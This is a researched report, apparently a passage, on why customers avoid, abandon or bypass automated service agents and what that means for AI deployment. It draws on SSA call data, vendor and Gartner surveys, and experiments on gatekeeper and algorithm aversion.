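# Why users reject or bypass automated agents, and what this means for the speed of AI deployment

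## How do people avoid automated agents, and how often?

An automated agent is any system that serves a person in place of a human worker. Banks, shops, airlines and government offices use automated agents to answer questions, take payments and deal with complaints. Many people try to get around them, usually to reach a human. How much this slows the spread of automation depends first on how people avoid these agents and how many do so.

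A bank customer finds an $84 charge on her statement from a shop she has never visited. She calls the number on the back of her card and reaches a phone tree, a recorded menu that routes callers by keypress or speech (the industry calls it interactive voice response, or IVR). None of the options is for disputing a charge. The bank's app has a chatbot, which answers typed questions, and the branch has a kiosk, a self-service screen that can print her statement but cannot cancel a payment. Some companies would now have an AI agent take the call instead. An AI agent runs on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and can take actions as well as answer questions, so it could look up the charge, open the dispute and credit the money back.

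Older chatbots handled problems like hers badly. Gartner (2023), a firm that sells research and advice to company managers, surveyed 497 customers in the winter of 2022–23. Among those who had used a chatbot at some stage, 58% of returns and cancellations were resolved, compared with 17% of billing disputes. The survey predates most AI agents, but its finding about how customers choose is still useful. They were only 2% more likely to use a chatbot for a return than for a billing dispute, so they were evidently not choosing based on what the chatbot could do, perhaps because they had no way of knowing.

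### Four kinds of avoidance

The simplest way to avoid an automated agent is to never start using it. A customer might walk past a kiosk to the counter, or hang up as soon as a synthetic voice answers. The deployer (the company or public body that put the agent there) may never learn that the customer wanted anything.

Other people start using an automated system but give up partway. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has an automated menu on its national phone line. Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up in that menu without giving a response or completing a task, according to an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency served 25.6 million callers in those months, so roughly one caller hung up in the menu for every seven who got some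 kind of service.

Bypassing an automated agent means reaching a human or using another channel instead. An AI phone bot has answered the Social Security Administration's line since April 2025. Callers with complicated problems can try to get past it by saying "agent", according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On other lines, people press zero, repeat "human" or swear.

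Some people try to override an automated system after it has made a decision they want reversed. AARP, a membership organisation for older Americans, describes the case of Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town. Her payments from the Social Security Administration had stopped because her old bank account no longer existed, and she needed to give the agency her new details. Its website did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out after several attempts, and she could not reach anyone by phone. The office of US Senator Lisa Murkowski eventually got the problem fixed. Nobody seems to count cases like this. Pollsters ask people whether they have tried to reach a human, but seldom whether the human changed the outcome.

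These behaviours appear differently in a deployer's records. A bypass appears as an escalation (the transfer of a case from an automated agent to a human), and an override may appear as a complaint. People who never start don't appear in the records, and those who abandon the attempt can look the same as satisfied customers.

### Resolution and containment

Deployers use two measures that are easy to confuse. The resolution rate is the share of requests that the automated agent or employee solves in the channel where people made them. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not anyone solved the problem.

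Suppose 100 customers call a bank about disputed charges. The automated agent resolves 20 of the disputes, 35 callers get through to an employee, and 45 hang up in frustration. The agent's resolution rate is 20%, but its containment rate, the share of callers who never reach an employee, is 65% because it includes those who hung up. If the bank then removes the option to press zero and 15 of the 35 give up as well, containment rises to 80%. A manager who tracks only containment would see this as progress, even though the agent still resolves only 20 disputes.

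Intercom charges for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the last answer was satisfactory, but also when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution", and its *Autonomous Resolution* calls the two kinds "hard" and "soft". A cardholder who reads a useless answer and closes the window therefore counts as a solved case. But according to Fin's billing guide, if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, the conversation counts as abandoned and the deployer pays nothing for it.

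Public bodies have the same problem. SSA's national line received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million of them (37%) and employees handled 33 million (35%). Callers abandoned another 23 million (25%), and 3 million (3%) got a busy signal. About 61 million calls never reached an employee, so the containment rate, as defined above, was 65%.

It is unknown how many of the 35 million automated calls solved the caller's problem. SSA offers its post-call survey only to people who speak to an employee, and 87% of those who answered said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency treats a call as abandoned in the menu only if the caller gave no response and completed no task, so a person who chose one option, heard an unhelpful answer and hung up probably counts as handled. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that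 until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response rather than each call, so the 37% is probably too high.

In January 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that technology allowed 90% of calls to "be resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". That figure includes callbacks, in which the caller speaks to an employee. It is also very unlikely to be a share of all callers, because the agency reported answering 75% of calls from October 2025 to April 2026.

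A better test is whether the customer comes back with the same issue. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer-service chats at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, uses records of whether each customer did so within three days. Satisfaction scores would have been a poor substitute because customers rated only about 15% of the chats. The three-day test still misses customers who give up without returning.

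### What people say and what they do

Gartner's 2026 customer survey offers some evidence of both stated preferences (what people say they like or would do) and actual preferences (what they choose when the choice takes time or money). Gartner surveyed 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March 2026. In the survey, 49% would have accepted help from a chatbot "if the company had provided one", while 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact (Gartner, 2026).

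Something other than refusal may account for a good part of the 42-point gap. The 49% were answering a hypothetical question, and its wording suggests that many of them had dealt with a company that had no chatbot. The 7% is a share of all latest contacts, including those where no chatbot was available. Calculating a refusal rate would require knowing how many people could have used a chatbot and chose another route. Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes the gap to people going elsewhere after a chatbot has misunderstood them, and only 27% say they would try one again after a bad experience. He advises companies to allow for the gap when they estimate how many customers will use a chatbot and how much it will earn.

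Gartner (2026) describes use of company chatbots as statistically unchanged since 2022, although the underlying technology has improved enormously. Gartner's earlier survey had put chatbot use at 8% of customers' most recent service contacts. Customers' use of outside AI tools for service problems, however, nearly doubled in a year, and they are now about three times as likely to turn to one of these tools as to the company's own chatbot. These customers are willing to use AI but avoid the version the company provides.

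### The vendors' polls

Most of the other figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Twilio, which published *How to Scale Automation Without Losing Customer Confidence*, sells software that companies use to run their calls, messages and AI agents. Parloa (2026) sells AI agents for customer service and paid the polling firm Propeller Insights for its survey. AnswerConnect (2026) sells the services of human receptionists and paid another polling firm, OnePoll. Twilio's Australian results come from a trade press article, *Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026).

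| Poll | Respondents | Behaviour in the question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilio, 18 markets | 7,652 people who had bought something online in the past six months | Have tried to bypass an AI agent to speak to a human | 78% |
| Lagonsin, on Twilio's Australian sample | Australians in the same survey | Try to avoid AI agents and speak to a human | 83% |
| Parloa | 1,001 US adults who had contacted customer service in the past year | Have actively circumvented a chatbot or phone tree to force a transfer | 53.6% |
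| AnswerConnect | 6,000 adults in the US, UK and Canada | Have requested a real person instead of AI | 82% |
| AnswerConnect | The same 6,000 | Would hang up if connected to AI | 31% (38% unsure) |

Most of these questions are about whether a person has ever done something, so someone who asked for a human once, years ago, counts among the 82%. The results cannot show the share of contacts in which people bypass an automated agent, which is the number that matters for a company's costs. The Australian "try to" is probably a looser wording of the same question as the global "have tried", although it sounds like a habit. Parloa used a stronger phrase and fewer people agreed to it, even though asking politely was the most common method.

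Parloa's press release and full report also give very different figures for how many people yell at automated systems. In the press release, 43.9% of the people who had circumvented a system, or about 24% of the whole sample, had yelled "human" or "person" into the phone, and 34.8% of those who had circumvented a system had pressed zero and random digits. In the full report (Parloa, 2026), 61.2% of consumers yelled at automation to reach a human faster. Different questions might explain the gap. The sample was online, and Propeller Insights did not weight it to match the US population.

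In a Twilio survey, Australians reportedly spend an average of 101 seconds trying to bypass AI and reach a person, while an AI interaction saves them 63 seconds. The 38-second difference is not necessarily a net loss per caller, because the savings and losses may fall on different contacts, and the figures do not come from call logs. Across all 18 markets, Twilio puts the loss at 81 seconds when an AI agent fails and then escalates. Australia is an outlier, with 57% of respondents saying they felt frustrated or undervalued when a company sent them to a bot, compared with 37% globally.

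Answers about preference are even more sensitive to wording, and they depend heavily on whether people are asked to assume that the AI works. AnswerConnect found that 85% would rather speak to a real person than to AI when contacting a business, but its question didn't mention waiting or whether either one would solve the problem. In a Twilio survey, a third of Australian respondents would prefer AI if it resolved their issue faster. In an earlier Twilio poll, reported by Customer Experience Dive, almost three in four people would opt for an AI agent if a quicker solution were certain. Parloa found that two-thirds of respondents would wait longer for a human, but the alternative it offered was faster automated help "with minor accuracy trade-offs".

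Companies that sell AI agents and companies that sell human answering services also both benefit from reporting that many people bypass automated agents. Parloa describes consumer resistance as a performance problem that better AI agents would fix. AnswerConnect treats similar frustration as evidence that people crave human connection. Their agreement that bypassing is widespread is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between rivals would normally be.

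Twilio also surveyed 660 senior managers at companies with at least 500 employees, who estimated that AI agents handle half of their customer service interactions, much higher than Gartner's 7%. Managers may count every contact that involves an AI agent, including those that a human finishes, and customers do not always realise that they have dealt with one. Large companies also automate more than small ones. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two figures, and finding it would require matching customers' answers to company records.

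### What call logs add

Call logs avoid the effects of survey wording, but their totals depend on how calls are counted. In the Social Security Administration's 2025 fiscal year, employees took 33 million calls. Another 21.3 million callers joined the queue for an employee but never spoke to one, because they hung up on hold, missed the callback or never got one. A further 3 million found the queues full. Together, these attempts to reach a person made up about six in ten calls.

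That figure overstates how often people refuse automated help. The automated service could verify benefits, replace a Medicare card, check a claim or send out certain forms, and the chatbot could answer 74 common questions. A caller like Dolores Taylor, who had a lapsed bank account, was offered little help that she could refuse. Most of the abandoned calls came from people who were tired of waiting for a human, so they are evidence of understaffing as much as of dislike for machines. In newer figures for October 2025 to April 2026, employees served 47% of 48.3 million calls and self-service handled 27%, leaving 25% served by neither.

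*Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) uses 2002 call records from a large US bank. Most callers seem to have finished their business in the automated system, while 50,000 to 65,000 each weekday asked for a human. The most likely reason is that many callers wanted something simple, such as a balance, which a phone tree can read out at once. The same callers may still insist on a person for a disputed charge, and a single avoidance rate for automation would hide that difference between tasks.

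### From one refusal to a slower rollout

A caller's refusal slows the spread of automated agents only if it costs the deployer money, usually the wages of the employee who takes the call instead. The deployer must notice the cost, it must be large enough to spoil the return on the investment, and managers must respond by deploying less.

Any of these steps can fail. If the customer with the $84 charge gives up, or takes her question to an outside AI tool, the bank doesn't pay an employee to help her and may even save money. A manager who looks at the containment rate will count her as a success. Some refusals are also easy to overcome. When Gartner (2026) asked unwilling customers what might change their minds about AI, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human.

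Avoidance may be reducing companies' financial returns from AI. Gartner separately surveyed 1,303 senior leaders across various industries between January and April 2026. Service departments had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the highest share among ten business functions, yet only 24% of service leaders could demonstrate positive financial returns across their AI projects. Gartner suggests that customers' low use of company chatbots may help explain why so few could. The survey did not test that explanation, and high costs or poor software could produce the same result.

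The disappointing returns have not yet led managers to spend less on AI. In August, Gartner (2026) reported that service leaders' spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets rose by 2%. These leaders also expected generative-AI chatbots to become their most valuable service channel within two years. A manager who sees customers avoiding a chatbot can buy a better one, make it harder to recognise as AI, or remove the option to reach a person, and the rollout continues in each case.

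## Why do customers wait for a person when a bot answers at once?

A chatbot answers within seconds, while a bank's phone queue may last ten minutes. Waiting for a person can still be sensible, because a customer whose chatbot fails has to join the queue anyway, now a few minutes later. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, turned this trade-off into a simple model and tested it in three experiments with paid participants. They later published a revised version in a journal as *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*

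### Counting the minutes

In the model, a customer who chooses a human waits in a queue for *w* minutes, and the employee then takes *s* minutes to solve the problem. The chatbot has no queue. It takes *b* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*. If it fails, the customer has to queue for an employee after all. The average times are:

- Human: *w* + *s*
- Chatbot: *b* + (1 − *p*) × (*w* + *s*)

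Suppose the cardholder with the $84 charge would wait 8 minutes for an employee, who would need 4 minutes to open the dispute, for a total of 12 minutes. The bank's chatbot takes 3 minutes and solves 40% of cases, so starting there takes 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.2 minutes on average. With these times, starting with the chatbot is faster on average whenever it solves more than 25% of cases (3 ÷ 12).

That average combines two very different experiences. Four in ten customers finish in 3 minutes. The other six spend 15 minutes, which is 3 minutes longer than if they had queued for a person from the start. Most people who try this chatbot will wish they hadn't, even though it saves customers time on average.

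The resolution rate also depends on the problem. In Gartner's 2023 survey, it was 17% for billing disputes and 58% for returns. At those rates, and with the same waiting times as above, the chatbot route would average 13 minutes for a dispute and 8 minutes for a return. Waiting for a person would therefore make sense for a dispute but not for a return.

A bank can reduce the time customers spend when they start with the chatbot, even without improving the chatbot. If customers whose chatbot failed waited only 2 minutes for an employee, the average would fall to 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6 minutes, and the worst case to 9. Even starting with a chatbot that never solved anything would then be faster than the ordinary queue, because customers could use it to jump the line. Unless the bank hired more staff, those who called an employee directly would wait longer.

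Companies also have a reason to keep customers with a chatbot too long. For *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) interviewed executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities. Once a company has paid to develop a chatbot, each extra minute of its use costs almost nothing, so in the paper's model the chatbot tries every fix it has before it transfers anyone. But these attempts take up the customer's time. If the bank's chatbot took 6 minutes instead of 3, it would have to solve at least half of all cases to save customers any time.

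### How often chatbots fail

Kagan and colleagues surveyed 400 people in two waves, in June 2022 and July 2023, asking some to recall a recent contact with a human and others one with a chatbot. Chatbots had resolved 34% of requests in the first wave and 42% in the second, while humans had resolved 79% and 87%. More than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute to start, compared with 24–33% of those who dealt with a human. Satisfaction averaged 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for humans.

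In the second wave, 54% of respondents said they usually preferred humans because humans can handle more complicated requests, and 16% because they like interacting with a person. Another 17% preferred chatbots for their speed, and 12% because they would rather not deal with a human. Most respondents who preferred humans therefore gave competence as their reason.

The survey also shows that the model makes chatbots look better than they are. In the model, every failure leads to a queue for an employee who solves the problem. In both waves of the survey, fewer than half of the people whose chatbot failed said that it had transferred them to someone else. The others had to call a different number or never got the problem solved. Only 27% of chatbot users in the first wave and 39% in the second had a choice of channel, so some of their dissatisfaction may come from having been forced to use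 a chatbot.

These figures rely on people's memories of chatbots from before or just after the release of ChatGPT. Current AI agents probably resolve more problems. The experiments depend less on the technology of the time because the researchers set the failure rates themselves.

### Why people avoid a faster route

The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each made 33 choices between a human channel and a chatbot channel, knowing how long each stage would last and how often the chatbot would fail. The software picked three of these choices at random, and the participant waited through them in real time before collecting a fixed payment. Someone who chose a slower channel therefore spent longer earning the same money.

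Stages lasted 20 seconds on average for some participants and 40 seconds for others. Across the 33 choices, the researchers varied the chatbot's resolution rate (from 25% to 75%), its speed, and the length of the queue if the chatbot failed. They balanced the choices so that a person who only wanted to save time would pick the chatbot in half of them.

The first experiment recruited 771 people, of whom 597 passed checks of comprehension and consistency. They chose the chatbot more often as it became faster or more reliable, as the model predicts. But when the chatbot saved time on average, between 30% and 90% of them chose it, depending on the choice and the version of the experiment, whereas people who cared only about saving time would always have done so.

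Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a stage that may fail and pass you on, even when doing so saves time on average. To separate its causes, they ran three versions of the experiment with the same average times.

| Version | What participants chose between | What could put them off the two-stage channel |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, fixed times | Two unnamed channels, one of which always had two service stages with a queue in between | Transfers |
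| Unnamed, uncertain times | Two unnamed channels, one of which might end after its first stage or continue to a queue and a second stage | Transfers and uncertain waits |
| Named, uncertain times | The same channels, now called "Live Agent" and "Chatbot" | Transfers, uncertain waits and algorithm aversion |

With fixed times and no names, participants picked the two-stage channel in about 4.4 of every 11 choices, when minimizing their time would have meant picking it in 5.5. The total wait was certain and no machine was involved, so they seem to have disliked the interruption itself, which is called transfer aversion. There is a hint of it outside the laboratory in Parloa's poll. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 13.4% of respondents ranked repeated transfers as their worst frustration with customer service, behind bots that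 misunderstood them (25.9%) and long hold times (22.8%).

Participants chose the two-stage channel less often when they did not know whether the first stage would be enough than when the channel's length was fixed. This uncertainty reduced use of the channel further, by roughly as much again. Many would accept a longer average wait if it meant knowing how long the wait would be. In the statistical model, uncertainty had almost four times the effect of naming the channels.

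The names alone reduced use of the chatbot by 0 to 10 percentage points. This reduction is the experiment's measure of algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. The effect was statistically significant only when the stages were long, and then only barely, on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. It would not have been significant at the usual 5% level on a two-sided test.

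### When being a machine matters

The researchers had also run two preliminary tests in which the human and the chatbot performed identically. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds with each and then chose which to use for another 40 seconds. Of these, 56 chose the human. In the other, 100 people chose between a first stage called a live agent and one called a chatbot. Each had a 50% chance of solving the problem and otherwise led to a queue and a human expert. Forty-nine people chose the live agent.

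These results rule out a strong bias in this setting against chatbots that perform as well as people, but samples of about 100 could easily miss a preference of several percentage points. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* also found no evidence of a difference between human agents and lifelike digital ones on simple service tasks when their abilities matched. Customers may still be less satisfied with identical service if they believe a bot provided it, as the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) reports.

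The "human" in the preliminary tests was only a name and a picture on a screen. Kagan and colleagues tried to make the difference between human and machine feel more real in the third experiment, which recruited 222 people and kept 177. For one group, research assistants played the live agents and exchanged typed messages with participants, and chatbot use fell by 7 percentage points compared with the named version of the first experiment. For another group, participants held down a button while they dealt with the human but responded to a series of prompts from the chatbot, and chatbot use fell by 10 points.

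The live chat is the more convincing of the two tests. In the other, holding down a button may take less attention than answering prompts, so the 10-point fall could reflect convenience. When the researchers asked a separate group about the two actions without mentioning humans or chatbots, 31% said holding the button felt more like dealing with a person and 27% said answering the prompts did, but this difference is too small to be meaningful.

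Kagan and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion, meaning that people who already dislike a route that may fail dislike it somewhat more when the first stage is a chatbot. The results fit this conclusion, but the evidence for amplification is weaker than the evidence that people dislike uncertainty and transfers.

Their estimates of how unpleasant participants found each stage support the same reading. Participants found a second with the chatbot no worse than a second with the human, but time spent queuing for and talking to a human counted about 23% more heavily after a chatbot failure than without one. If these weights held for the cardholder's bank, its chatbot would have to solve about 42% of cases, not 25%, before customers were indifferent between the two routes, which is as high as the better of the two chatbot resolution rates in the survey.

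### What increased use of the chatbot

The second experiment tested two changes to the information customers receive. It recruited 539 people, kept 427, and compared them with participants in the named version of the first experiment.

One group saw the average total time for each channel next to every choice. This increased use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when stages were long. When stages were short, the increase was at most five points and not significant. Participants already had the information to work out the averages, so the gain came from doing the arithmetic for them. Showing the averages also reduced the extra weight they gave to time after a failure from 23% to 15%, which would lower the break-even resolution rate in the bank example from 42% to 38%.

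Telling callers the average times can mislead them as well as help them. If the bank correctly said that the chatbot route takes 10.2 minutes on average and the queue takes 12, six in ten callers who chose the chatbot as a result would still finish later than if they had queued. A bank could avoid many of those disappointments by also telling callers how often the chatbot resolves their type of problem.

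The other change concerned candour. The original chatbot admitted when it could not solve a problem, while the one it was compared with always suggested a solution, whether right or wrong. Candour increased use by 5 to 10 percentage points when the stages were short and made no detectable difference when they were long. It may matter more in practice, because participants already knew the failure rate and real customers usually do not. Gartner advises companies to start with the types of problem their chatbots reliably solve and to tell customers clearly what those are. A cardholder who knew that the chatbot could not open disputes could skip it and save 3 minutes.

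Faster access to a human after a failure also made the chatbot more popular. To estimate what the changes would be worth to a company, Kagan and colleagues simulated a help line in which customers arrive at random and each takes the same time to serve. Customers whose chatbot had failed had a 10% shorter wait than those who went straight to a human, while the average wait stayed the same. At best, this cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. Combining the shorter wait with candour and average times saved up to 19.7%.

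The savings were greatest with medium-length queues, because customers have little reason to try a chatbot when queues are short, and most already use it when queues are very long. The estimates assume that real customers behave like the participants.

Another reason for caution about the 19.7% is that the abstract of the journal version mentions neither the savings nor the ways to increase use. It gives an example of a company that fails to anticipate customers' aversion, makes poor decisions about technology and staff, and ends up with higher costs. The reference list of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* also omits the earlier research behind the average-time treatment, so the researchers may have dropped that part of the work. The findings on gatekeeper aversion and algorithm aversion appear in both versions.

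Using a chatbot more does not necessarily mean employing fewer people. In the simulations by Dada and colleagues, adding a chatbot sometimes led the company to keep its staff and have them spend longer on each case before passing it on. When a good chatbot was cheap to develop and wages were moderate or high, the most profitable arrangement had no front-line employees, only experts who took the cases the chatbot could not solve. When the cost of improving the chatbot rose steeply, it paid to develop one that solved only about 29% of requests and to keep people on the front line.

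### From seconds to real disputes

Participants in these experiments lost very little time by refusing the chatbot. In the choices most favourable to it, the chatbot saved an average of 10 seconds with short stages and 20 seconds with long ones. A participant who gave up 20 seconds to avoid a possible transfer might not give up 20 minutes. But doubling the length of every stage made people less willing to use the chatbot, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. If they had ignored the time savings because they were trivial, larger savings should have made them more willing. It is unknown whether this decline in willingness continues over waits of many minutes.

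The experiments also made the human option unusually attractive. Participants knew exactly how long they would wait for a human, who then solved the problem every time. Real callers seldom know how long they will wait or whether the person will solve their problem. In the first wave of the survey, only about three in ten people had received an estimate of the waiting time. Customers who dislike uncertain waits could turn to the chatbot if the queue for a person might last anywhere from 5 minutes to an hour.

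The experiments were simplified in other ways that probably made participants less reluctant to use a bot than real customers are. Nobody in them had money at stake in a dispute, acted on a wrong answer, or had to explain a problem twice. In a separate survey, Dada and colleagues found that customers would wait longer for a transfer if the first agent passed on the details of their case.

Some field evidence supports the model's basic structure. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, examined chats in which a human took over because the request was beyond the AI's abilities. Customers came back with the same problem about as often after these chats as after chats a human had handled throughout, but the takeovers took customers additional time. The second stage can therefore succeed after the first fails, as the model assumes.

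The effect of experience is harder to study in such an experiment. Kagan and colleagues found no sign that participants changed their behaviour over the 33 choices, but participants made all of them before experiencing any of the results, so they had little to learn from. In *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its phone tree with a voice-based AI system. When the system failed to recognise what callers said, more of them asked for a human. For relatively complex requests, callers who had used the system before complained less, which suggests that some reluctance fades with practice.

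Many real customers also have to start with the chatbot. They then show their gatekeeper aversion by trying to bypass it, which takes time that the model does not count. If the cardholder spends 2 of her 3 minutes with the chatbot typing "agent", the bank's records may show a failed conversation even though she never told the chatbot her problem.

Better AI should weaken gatekeeper aversion even if attitudes to machines stay the same. If the bank's chatbot solved 90% of cases, customers who started there would need an average of 4.2 minutes, and only one in ten would face the 15-minute route. Tangermann reports that in Parloa's poll, about 85% said they would be likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. But customers act on the resolution rate they expect, and they may have formed that expectation with a much worse chatbot. Gartner found that few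 customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, so if a bank installs a far more capable AI agent, its customers may take a long time to discover the improvement.

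## Do people object to the machine, to losing control or to the company's motives?

In the waiting-time experiments, calling the first stage a chatbot put off few people who would otherwise have used it. But unlike a bank's customers, the participants had little to object to, because they could always pick the human and no company was saving on wages at their expense.

Suppose the cardholder with the $84 charge refuses to use her bank's AI agent. She may dislike dealing with machines, in which case she would probably avoid ChatGPT as well. She may resent having no alternative, and be happy to try the agent if a person were also available. Or she may believe the bank installed it to save money at her expense, in which case a share of the savings might change her mind.

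### The machine itself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer and used details from real past students' applications to forecast how well those students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw those results, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast that came close enough.

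In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model beat the humans. But participants who had watched it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to use it, so they did not start out hostile to it.

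Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what they called algorithm appreciation. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, although they knew little about how the algorithm worked. Experts tended to be more averse. Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion conflict less than their names suggest, since people in both sets of experiments were fairly willing to use an algorithm they had not seen fail.

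Most of this early work concerned forecasts and advice, and attitudes have changed since. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to AI is at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative. The gap has narrowed over time, especially in judgements of competence, and is close to zero in the most recent years. It is also smaller in more realistic experiments, so some of the aversion probably came from asking people to react to an AI they had only read about.

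An average near zero can include strong reactions in both directions. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports on another meta-analysis, by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, which covered 163 studies and 93 kinds of decision. They found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for attention to them as individuals. People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and resist it in therapy, medical diagnosis and job interviews. When a cardholder disputes a charge, finding the transaction is impersonal work, but she may want to explain to a person that she has never been to the shop.

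The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, while Qin, Lu and colleagues found that people appreciated tangible robots more than intangible algorithms. This may be because they drew on different studies and compared different reactions, but if people generally disliked machines, the results should have been more consistent.

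Polls also suggest that few people would insist on a human on principle. Verint, which sells customer-service automation, surveyed 5,000 US consumers in early 2026. Ballard's *61% of Customers Now Prefer Human Agents* reports that 69% of those who preferred a human said they would switch to automated service if it could fully resolve their issue. The other 31%, about 19% of all respondents, did not say they would switch. Verint has an interest in that share being low, and people often don't do what they tell pollsters they will. But some of the 19% may doubt that the automated service would work as promised, rather than object on principle.

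### Losing control

Perceived control is a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them. In customer service, it can mean being able to choose between a machine and a person, change what the machine has done, or leave partway through. Psychologists use "reactance" for the resentment people feel when someone takes away a choice they thought they had. A customer who has to use a machine can feel reactance even if she would have chosen the machine anyway.

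Research on kiosks and other self-service technology tested this idea long before AI agents existed. *Effects of personal control on adoption of self-service technology innovations* (Lee and Allaway, 2002) examined whether giving people more personal control over a new service would make it seem less risky and more valuable, and make them more willing to adopt it. The experiment at least partly supported 11 of the 12 hypotheses.

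Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach (2008) compared forced with optional use of self-service in a scenario experiment about rail travel. Forcing people to use it made them think worse of both the technology and the company, which made them more inclined to switch provider and complain to others. Offering an employee as a fallback offset much of the harm. People with more experience of self-service minded less.

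*Attitudes to forced adoption of new technologies in public transportation services* reports a survey of passengers whose transport company had closed its staffed ticket counters, leaving only machines. Acceptance depended largely on how well passengers thought the machines performed and how easy they were to use. Losing the counter may therefore matter less to someone who finds the machine easy. However, the survey measured attitudes after the change, when passengers who needed a ticket had little alternative.

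Queues can push people towards a machine without anyone forcing them. *Why wait?* describes an experiment in which people read a scenario and chose between self-service and an employee. Waiting lines motivated them to use the machine, but how much depended partly on how good they expected it to be, how anxious technology made them and how much they wanted to deal with a person. A company that cuts counter staff can therefore raise kiosk use while still formally offering a choice, though customers who see an hour-long queue beside an idle machine may not feel they have one.

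Control over the result matters as well as control over the channel. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule half of the forecasts. Participants who could make changes were considerably more likely to use the model, which made their forecasts more accurate. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference, so people seemed to want some control rather than as much as possible.

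Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task, forecasting hourly bicycle rentals. The model used features such as temperature and time of day, and its forecasts were off by an average of 80 bikes. When participants could not change the forecasts, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Some participants also saw charts of how each feature affected the forecast. Of those, 63.9% used the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 180.

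A bank could apply this finding by letting cardholders edit a dispute before the AI agent files it, or reverse a step afterwards. That may make them more willing to use the agent than a page explaining how it works would. The analogy is loose, because the forecasters were choosing a tool for their own work, while a bank customer is delegating a task to the agent.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* comes closer to the customer's position. In it, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Each system had a random mix of features, including the rate at which it wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%). The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that participants chose a system.

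| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision, with AI screening or advice | 27.2 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

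Applicants valued an appeal about as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. The same was true of the option to ask for a human from the start. This suggests that applicants didn't want an appeal only to correct mistakes, because they would then have valued it more when the system made more of them. Much of the demand for both options may therefore remain even if the AI becomes more accurate.

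That conclusion depends on how carefully people read the choices. A participant comparing two lists of six features may count the attractive ones without working out that an appeal is worth more when the system errs more often. The descriptions also left out how well appeals worked and how often the human was wrong. Still, the job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections.

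### What happens when people do not get their choice

The experiments on self-service compare people who have a choice with people who do not. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went further by asking people what they wanted and then giving some of them the opposite. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute typed conversation. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other.

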